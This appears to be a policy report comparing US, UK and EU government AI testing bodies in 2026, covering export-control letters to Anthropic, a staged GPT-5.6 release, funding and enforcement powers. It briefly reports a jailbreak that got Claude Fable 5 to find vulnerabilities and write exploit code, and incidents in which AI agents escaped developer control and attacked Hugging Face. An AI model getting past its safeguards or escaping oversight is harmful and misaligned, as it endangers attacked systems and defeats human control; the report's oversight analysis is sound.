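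Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, argued for publication in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on June 26. Budd (2026) agreed that the NSA's expertise was critical and that adversaries might steal American technology. But he wrote that open findings help other researchers, and that the center's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He asked officials to let the center publish "to the extent possible".

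Appealing to competition with China was probably the best way to persuade this White House. That appeal does less to inform the public about American models, because officials can largely satisfy it by releasing only the reports on Chinese models, which is roughly what they have done. In November, ABC News still described the center as having stopped publishing its research. NIST has posted a few items from the center since June, but the reports on American models have not resumed.

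### The letter to Anthropic

On June 9, the day the Journal reported the pause, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Their prompts got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), although Bessent does not oversee AI testing.

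At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Lutnick. It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a license, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

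Lutnick used export law, under which the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs export controls, can privately inform a company by letter that a product needs a license. It is an open question whether an AI company "exports" anything when its model answers a person abroad, as a Harvard Law Review essay explains. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House hearing in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. Ordinary license applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments. This kind of letter therefore avoids most of the consultation rules that McCubbins, Noll and Weingast saw as a means of control.

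Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It added that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Administration officials, however, say that Amazon raised a danger and Anthropic failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

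The center had a part in this, though apparently a small one. Transformer reports that the center seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall received a briefing on the model's capabilities. Politico lists seven people who weighed in on the White House's first response, including Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick and Kessler, but not Fall. Fall's technical meetings with Anthropic began the following Monday.

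Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. The company trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos again, reserving the right to change the list at any time. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he withdrew the controls altogether four days later, citing the bureau's evaluation of "diversion risks". Fable returned on July 1.

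Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company gave the task in Amazon's exploit demonstration to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and that all of them could do it. If that is right, switching off Fable did little to keep this ability from attackers. Anthropic also wrote that the center's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong".

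Anthropic had an obvious interest in both claims. Because the center's reports were on hold, the public learned the center's opinion of Fable from the company that sells it. The center could also hold that opinion and still have some concern, because strong safeguards can have a weakness.

### The request to OpenAI

In late June, before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, Cairncross's office and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to limit the release to government-approved partners, an unnamed source told Axios. The administration reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to find threats before hostile users got the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). Lutnick, who discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted to be sure every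 relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

OpenAI complied. It announced a limited preview on June 26 in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), and about 20 partners got access. The center evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer the center's questions. The general release followed on July 9.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When officials stepped in | Three days after release | Before release |
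| Form | License requirement, with penalties | Request |
| Reason given at the time | None in the letter | Security concerns, according to an unnamed source |
| Access in the meantime | None for two weeks, then Mythos for approved organizations | About 20 approved partners |
| General release | July 1 (Fable) | July 9 |
| The center's part | Tested the old and new safeguards | Evaluated the model |

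Accounts differ on whether the administration approved GPT-5.6. An unnamed source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it had. A White House official, also unnamed, replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and pointed to the June 2 order. Quartz (2026) reports that Altman described an approval process on the record. He said it involved Lutnick, Bessent and Cairncross, and that federal reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. The official is right that OpenAI needed no license, but the company had just seen a competitor lose its two best products overnight, which limited its freedom to refuse.

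The center's findings probably mattered more here than in Anthropic's case, since its tests came before the wide release and OpenAI had to deal with the reviewers' concerns. It isn't clear which concerns came from the center. Transformer considers the center's role peripheral in both decisions and points out that the companies' safety documents for these models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the center. This is some evidence for that view, though the center may pass on its findings privately.

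### Did politics override the testers?

A stronger claim is that politicians knew what the testers thought and went against it. The timing of the June 12 letter does little to settle this, because it came during the administration's feud with Anthropic but also within days of Amazon's discovery.

The comparison with OpenAI is more useful. An unnamed source described GPT-5.6 as having "Mythos-like" capability, yet OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic, which the administration was already fighting, received a legal order. A regulator that avoids conflict with powerful allies would act this way. However, Anthropic's Fable was already on sale, so a request to delay it would have come too late, and OpenAI had been showing its model to the White House since before Anthropic's shutdown. Anthropic also had very powerful allies in Bessent and Wiles, who took its side on reopening.

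The best testimony is Kessler's at the House hearing, which S&P Global (2026) covered. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny it, but said that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that was the job of another part of Commerce and named the center.

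That answer gives the center a larger role than any other account does. But S&P Global does not report Kessler saying what the center found or whether it recommended a license. The answer is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement about the center's opinion, unless the testers admired the safeguards and still thought the model too dangerous to spread. Congress could resolve this by asking for whatever the center wrote about Fable before 5:21 p.m. on June 12.

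Without that document, the evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that senior officials took a drastic step through a procedure that did not require them to hear from the testers, and that the center's head was apparently not among those who shaped it. Nobody has shown that they rejected the center's advice.

If they did reject it, they chose more restriction, the opposite of what one would expect from politicians who want a fast-growing industry. Some of Trump's technology allies were dismayed. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, warned that limiting access to the best American models would undercut the President's own strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Political control can therefore make a testing institute unpredictably strict as well as lenient, and companies can't plan for either.

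Members of Congress objected mainly to the method. In a June 18 letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) called the action a significant new use of export controls and asked what it meant for other AI developers. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained at the hearing that officials were making policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of funding more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security.

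Kessler also told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary process. This may help the center, because a company that refuses government testing now has to consider how Commerce might respond.

### Closer to the White House

Fall resigned in July, about three months after taking the job. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) attributes the news to two unnamed sources, and a Commerce spokesperson confirmed that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would act as head of the center. Neither Fall nor the department gave a reason, according to *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026). No evidence connects the resignation to the release of GPT-5.6 less than two weeks earlier. Raman's double role leaves the center with a part-time head, but it has one advantage, because the June 2 order requires the security agencies to consult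 the director of NIST, who now also runs the center.

On September 29, after several incidents in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control, Trump announced a voluntary safety pact, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX attended the White House meeting. Companies that sign agree to keep internal controls that make their technology behave as intended, fix problems promptly and have outside auditors check that their models don't hack into other systems.

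Trump called the pact "morally binding". It has no stated penalties, companies can apparently choose their own auditors, and they don't have to publish the findings, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Trump promised a board to oversee AI safety without saying who would sit on it, and the administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies. The center would be an obvious choice to do this because it already has testing agreements with most of the leading developers. An auditor whom the company picks and pays has a reason to be lenient, and without published findings or an official check, outsiders can't tell whether an audit was careful.

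Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) lists members including the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the head of the federal personnel office and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, which is investigating AI companies. It lists nobody from Commerce. The group reports to Trump and Wiles, and its job is to keep America ahead in AI while protecting the interests of all Americans. This resembles a dual mandate, but the Force has no stated powers over companies.

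A November Associated Press story described the center's informal reporting line to a White House office, citing two former officials who stayed anonymous to protect current staff from repercussions. The story does not name the office or the person who made the request. The White House gave no reason and instead discussed the Super Intelligence Force in its statement, but this doesn't establish that the Force is the unnamed office.

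The events of June partly support the view that this closeness will bring the center prominence and money. The people who decided what happened to Fable had direct access to the President, while the center's director reported to the head of NIST, who reports to the Commerce Secretary. A tester who can brief the chief of staff before a decision is more useful than one who holds technical meetings afterward. The White House also writes the budget request and can press Congress to fund it. British experience suggests that a testing institute can have this access without being silenced. Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and companies still publicly credit the institute for the flaws it finds.

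An informal reporting line is a poor way to get these benefits. A formal line would show who receives the center's findings and who may comment on them, so Congress could question those people. If the line is informal, an official can ask for a softer conclusion over the phone, and as long as the center publishes nothing about American models, the public has no report in which it might notice the change.

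## The UK AI Security Institute: more money without legal powers

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month as the United States, and also without passing a law. Rishi Sunak, then the prime minister, had already put £100 million into a forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce. At a summit at Bletchley Park, leading developers agreed to let the institute test their models before release. Economic growth was part of the argument from the start. The founding document, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, named growth and productivity among AI's benefits before it turned to the institute's work. (DSIT is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.)

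### A new name in Munich

On February 14, 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, the science secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to the House of Commons science committee. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which the department would handle through other programs. It would keep studying how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and the institute was instructed to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

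The British renaming barely reduced the institute's focus on catastrophic risk. At the end of the letter, Kyle warned that danger might come "from the models themselves" and not only from people misusing them. Four months later, Lutnick did not name that risk in his mission statement for the American center.

The timing still looked like a concession to Washington, because three days before the Munich speech Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign an international declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. But British politicians had been asking for a similar change since before Trump returned to office. IT Pro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’* describes a House of Lords report that called fears for human existence exaggerated. The peers wanted more attention to near-term dangers such as cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation.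 Kyle put both on the institute's list but kept the longer-term worry.

The renaming also suited the government's growth plans. In January, Kyle (2025) had written to the same committee about "a bold new AI blueprint to accelerate growth", the AI Opportunities Action Plan. The government titled its February press release "Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth" and used it to announce a partnership with Anthropic on public services. This made the department that housed the institute a partner of a company whose models the institute tests. Kyle argued that Britain could not seize AI's opportunities without reducing its risks.

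By March 2026, the official description of the institute's job had come to include growth. In a written parliamentary answer, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that it works with security experts to ensure that AI "delivers on its potential for UK growth", while also assessing risks with companies (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). This resembles the language of a dual mandate, but one sentence is weak evidence that the researchers' priorities changed.

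### The money

ABC News's and Transformer's comparisons with CAISI imply that the institute's budget is roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Bloomberg calls the institute the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) told an audience in October that the institute has over a hundred technical experts. It has recruited them even though it pays less than the private sector.

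On October 24, 2026, HM Treasury announced an extra £120 million for the institute in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*. At about $1.30 to the pound, that is nearly two years of funding at the rate above, so its effect on the yearly budget depends on how many years it has to last. The Budget then provided £500 million for measures that include testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defenses and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives that total and £200 million from the previous Spending Review, but not the institute's share of either. The £120 million may be part of the £500 million.

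British ministers therefore haven't kept the institute short of money, though they could cut its budget or move it to another department without repealing any law. Narayan now attends Cabinet and works in both the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which is also responsible for helping companies grow.

### Seventeen days

More money buys researchers and computing power, but it doesn't oblige companies to hand over their models. Before the 2024 election, Politico reported that the institute could not get some models before release despite the promises made at Bletchley Park, and Computer Weekly covered the Commons science committee's concern. According to Wired-Gov, the committee wanted the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models. Naming developers would have been a penalty of sorts that needed no new law.

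In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Politico first reported the request on September 24, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and offered it only to American organizations. On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

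The White House wanted American systems secured before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). That is a reasonable aim if a model is good at finding software flaws, because defenders benefit from a head start. A senior official told Politico that this had been US policy "with every new frontier model". But Anthropic said in June that both governments had tested Fable's safeguards before its launch, so if the policy existed then, it can only have determined which government tested first.

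The administration reversed itself within weeks. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, ministers announced in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the institute was evaluating the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

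*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was longer for at least one company, because the institute had already gone without Mythos 5.1.

A legal right to test models might not have prevented all this. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of such a right among ten gaps in Britain's framework, but also notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company caught between that law and a White House request might delay its British launch. The law would have had the least effect on Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering to British customers.

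A legal right could also reduce some of the goodwill the institute gets from companies. Companies have given it more than a statute would probably require, including time with their engineers. But that goodwill is a weak basis for a national testing program, because a third party can end it with a request.

### What the institute publishes

A tester that needs a company's permission has a reason to soften its public criticism of that company. The institute's first results, released in May 2024, covered five models and identified them only by color. By the end of that year, it was naming models in joint reports with the American institute. Developers have published many of its later findings in their own safety documents.

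Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the department's annual report, write that the institute's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that the tests are useful to developers. But no one can use a total like this to compare companies or to find out whether a company fixed the flaws before launch.

There is no public evidence that a minister or a company has delayed or softened one of the institute's findings. Such interference would be hard to detect, because outsiders who read only a developer's summary can't know what the testers originally wrote. Another evaluator's experience suggests the risk is real. On November 30, Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told the prime minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Byrne did not name the evaluator, and Anthropic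 may have had security reasons.

Parliament has also had trouble arranging a meeting with the institute. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026), as it was then called, complained to the director, Henry de Zoete, that it had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for a date, which then fell in a recess when its members were unavailable. The delay may be due to a small staff and a busy summer, but an institute with no statutory basis depends heavily on members of Parliament understanding why it matters.

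### The promised AI bill

Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The new government repeated the promise to the Commons science committee. It said it would shortly publish a consultation and put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

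The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* cites media reports that ministers intended the bill to make the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and to turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. Neither change would necessarily have included a right to demand a model. According to SCL, the statutory footing was supposed to strengthen the institute's "voluntary collaboration role".

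In February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing unnamed Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. That July, a member of Parliament asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. The minister, Clark (2025), replied in *AI Security Institute* that AI was "the defining opportunity of our generation" and that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems "at the point of use". Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave much the same answer in April 2026 when asked about independent safety assessments before companies develop dangerous systems.

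Regulating AI at the point of use works well for many products, since a medical regulator, for example, knows far more about a diagnostic tool than a general AI agency would. But this approach is poorly suited to a model that does harm before anyone has bought it. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, when they escaped and attacked Hugging Face while no hospital or bank was using them.

Critics raised this gap repeatedly during 2026. In a Lords debate in June, published by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, which had called the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". In September Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, sent Narayan a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asking whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face incident.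 She also objected to a new job for Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who had written the growth plan of January 2025. Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Onwurah called this a "clear conflict of interest".

Narayan's language had changed by October. In his speech he said, "We will legislate wherever necessary," and told companies not to release systems they could not control. The measures announced that day were more cautious. The government would consider ways to report serious AI incidents and near misses through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and explore protecting essential services against AI that evades human oversight.

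That bill sets rules for services such as energy, water and health, and adds data centers and outside IT providers, which would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It deals mostly with the organizations that an AI model might attack, so it isn't a substitute for the bill Labour promised. Ministers could amend it to cover developers, but as of early December 2026 Britain has no law on frontier AI safety, and the government has not introduced the promised bill.

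The Guardian's report, if correct, is direct evidence that political pressure caused the delay. The ministers' answers suggest another cause, a sincere belief that existing regulators do the job better, and the two could easily have reinforced each other. The business committee's report argues that regulation can support growth, because people won't adopt AI they don't trust. It cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, but these don't show how much of that depends on a safety law.

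### Regulators that do have powers

Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act, which covers social media and other online services. Kendall (2025), Kyle's successor as science secretary, described its powers in a letter to the science committee.

| | AI Security Institute | Ofcom, under the Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|
| Getting information | By agreement | Can demand it from companies and their suppliers |
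| Examining systems | Tests the models that companies share | Can watch tests of algorithms remotely and carry out audits |
| Staff of the company | Talk to testers voluntarily | Can face interviews; named senior managers can face prosecution |
| If the company refuses | No penalty | Fines up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

But the Deregulation Act 2015 requires many British regulators with legal powers to "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth" and to consider the importance of acting only when necessary and in proportion. This growth duty took effect in 2017, and the government extended it to Ofcom and to the energy and water regulators in 2024. "Have regard" is weak legal wording, since a regulator can consider growth and still fine a company, but it gives the company's lawyers an extra argument. If Parliament ever made the institute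 a regulator, ministers would probably want the growth duty to apply to it too.

Ministers have also pressed regulators more directly. In December 2024 Keir Starmer, then the prime minister, and two senior ministers wrote to the main regulators asking for proposals to boost growth. On January 21, 2025, the government replaced Marcus Bokkerink, the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), well before his term ended. Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon's British business, became interim chair. Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, said Bokkerink had made way for someone who shared the government's strategic direction.

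The government argued that slow and unpredictable merger reviews were driving investors away, and that an elected government may choose people who agree with its economic policy. Elena Kagan's argument for presidential control would support the second point, and ministers announced the change openly. Critics replied that competition itself drives growth by forcing established firms to improve. They also objected to putting a former Amazon executive in charge of an authority that had just gained new powers over the largest technology companies.

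It is hard to find a clear effect in the CMA's decisions. In March 2025 it ended a long inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, concluding that it had no grounds for a merger investigation. This was not clearly a softening, because the CMA had already let through Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic under Bokkerink. In October 2025, under Gurr, it used its new powers to designate both Google and Apple for special rules. The chair also doesn't decide individual merger cases. The effect on other regulators could be larger, because each now had a reason to think politicians were more likely to retaliate.

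### The directors' letter

On November 29, 2026, the institute's two directors sent a four-page letter to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. The institute posted it the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

The directors wrote that developers have begun to use existing models to help build new ones, and that there is evidence this has sped up progress. They called it highly uncertain whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. They warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. They concluded that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but said they "remain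 highly uncertain" about this.

The letter also contained figures on cyberattacks, summarized in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026). The institute had found that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. Over a year, tasks become almost three times as long with an eight-month doubling time and more than five times as long with a five-month one.

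On November 30, Burnham read a parliamentary committee two passages from the directors' letter and added remarks that went somewhat further than the directors had. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) attributes to the letter the statement that self-improvement without humans "has come a lot closer in recent months", but the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) shows that Burnham said those words himself between two quotations. The phrase "dangerous tipping point" was also his.

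In this case, Burnham amplified the institute's warning, which was useful to him because he had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. An institute that depends on ministers for funding might be tempted to supply whatever alarm or reassurance a prime minister wants. The directors' repeated statements of uncertainty suggest that they resisted this temptation, because a letter written to please him would have been more definite.

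Burnham responded with a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and four principles for an international agreement. Under these principles, humans must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should also serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

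For the third principle, Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI labs. They would see much more than testers do when given a finished model shortly before release, and they might catch an escape like the one in July as it happens. For now, he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, which they can decline.

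## The EU AI Office: strong powers and a small staff

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company that ignores a formal question about its AI model, whereas a company can turn down the British institute's help without consequence. The Commission gets this power from the AI Act, a 2024 law, and uses it through its AI Office. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the rules cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters.

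Since August 2, 2025, developers of frontier models, which the Act calls general-purpose models with "systemic risk", have had to assess and reduce the danger of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these dangers. For the first year the Commission could only talk to companies about their duties, because its enforcement powers did not take effect until August 2, 2026.

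### The enforcement ladder

The powers escalate roughly from asking questions to imposing fines. The article numbers below come from *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese financial news service Yicai.

| Step | Article | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | – | Discuss safety practices and ask for voluntary documents | Since 2025 |
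| Request for information | 91 | Demand documents and answers | Since August 24 |
| Model evaluation | 92 | Get access to a model and test it | None |
| Corrective measures | 93 | Require a company to obey the rules or reduce a risk | None |
| Market restriction | 93 | Have a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| Fine | 101 | Charge up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million | None |

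The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide sales, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. For a company with sales of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with sales below €500 million.

The Commission can fine a company without going through every enforcement step. If a company doesn't answer a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company for not responding, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wouldn't have to prove that the model was dangerous to impose this fine.

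Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate a model if a company's answers are not enough to judge whether it obeys the rules. It can also go straight to an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The Commission can order a company to reduce a particular risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern, so the Office would have trouble using some of its strongest powers if it couldn't carry out evaluations.

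Even a recall has limits. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can say it has shut down the model in question and now uses a different one (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). He suggested that regulators could instead require precautions, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company fixes a safety problem.

### One office, two jobs

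The AI Office is part of the European Commission and has no independent board. The Commission describes the Office's job as enforcing the rules for general-purpose models and also promoting "an innovative ecosystem of trustworthy AI". The Office has one unit for AI safety and another for regulation and compliance, but also units for AI innovation and for excellence in AI and robotics. It has had this dual mandate from the start. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reports that the Commission already planned to combine sanctions with support for research when it presented the Office's structure in May 2024.

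The same official can be responsible for both promoting AI and overseeing it. The Office's lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, supports "innovation and adoption" as well as the testing of models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has to answer critics who think Europe uses too little AI and others who think it regulates AI too lightly.

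This dual mandate is unusual because most of the frontier companies are American. An official who wants to build up Europe's own AI industry has little reason to protect OpenAI and might be tempted to treat it harshly. The main exception is Mistral, which is French. The Office's two roles are more likely to conflict over customers. European businesses use American models, so taking one off the market would slow the adoption that the Office promotes.

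The Commission, which is led by politicians, would decide whether to impose a fine. Even if civil servants prepare a case carefully, commissioners may want to wait because of a trade dispute.

### The competitiveness agenda

European leaders have worried for years that the EU writes rules for technologies that other countries build. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a growing tension between the EU's ambition to lead through regulation and its concern about competitiveness. It noted that critics argued a fixation on rules could deepen Europe's industrial weaknesses and deter investment.

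In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. A Commission spokesperson replied that there would be "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause". By November, the Commission was preparing to propose a delay of about a year for key parts of the law. Headlines on both developments appear in the archive of Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks.

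The US government also objected. President Trump has called existential risk from AI a "hoax", and Vice President JD Vance warned European leaders against excessive AI regulation at the Paris summit in February 2025, four months before Lutnick told the American testing center to resist foreign rules. American opposition continued in 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen acknowledged it at a conference that autumn but said she would keep seeking an international agreement. She argued that well-designed regulation creates the trust that innovation depends on.

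Late technical standards were also a practical reason to delay the rules for high-risk systems. Companies needed the standards to show how they could comply, and in autumn 2025 the European standards bodies were still taking exceptional measures to speed up their work. Lobbying and late standards both made a postponement more likely, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

### What the Omnibus changed

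The postponement came in the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act and entered into force on July 27, 2026. The delay mainly affects "high-risk" systems, meaning AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit scoring or medical devices. The term does not refer to frontier models or catastrophic risk.

| Subject | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
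| Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |
| Safety duties for frontier models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |

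The law also made it easier to process personal data to detect bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* adds that the law extended some small-company exemptions to somewhat larger companies.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office the added job of enforcing the Act for AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and for systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. FEDIL's *AI Act Update*, a guide from Luxembourg's industry federation, warns companies not to read the law as a general slowdown in enforcement.

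The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules but not the frontier rules, which suggests that objections from European businesses counted for more than pressure from Washington. The high-risk rules affect thousands of European businesses, which have workers and voters behind them, while the frontier rules affect a few companies, most of them American. If pressure from Washington had decided the matter, the frontier rules would probably have been delayed first. George Stigler's theory of electoral pressure fits the result better. However, the frontier duties had already been in force for nearly a year when the Omnibus passed, and most of the companies had signed a code of practice on how to meet them, so delaying them would have been more awkward.

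### About forty people

Before the Office opened in June 2024, the Commission planned for it to have more than 140 staff. In a 2026 parliamentary answer, Virkkunen said that the Office had reached that number and that its safety unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

Other counts differ slightly. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit at 36 people in late July, and the New York Times counted about 40 in September. Virkkunen's higher figure came before both, so the counts don't show steady growth. The unit may have lost a few people and replaced them, or the sources may have counted vacancies and temporary staff differently. On any of these counts, the safety unit makes up less than a third of the Office.

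The Office has struggled to hire from the beginning. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* criticised it for still having no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser more than 100 days after it was set up. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that at least two of the Office's staff had left for the UK institute that year. It put the Office's budget at €46.5 million, compared with the £100 million the UK institute started with. The gap in money for testing could be larger than these figures suggest, because the Office has several other jobs.

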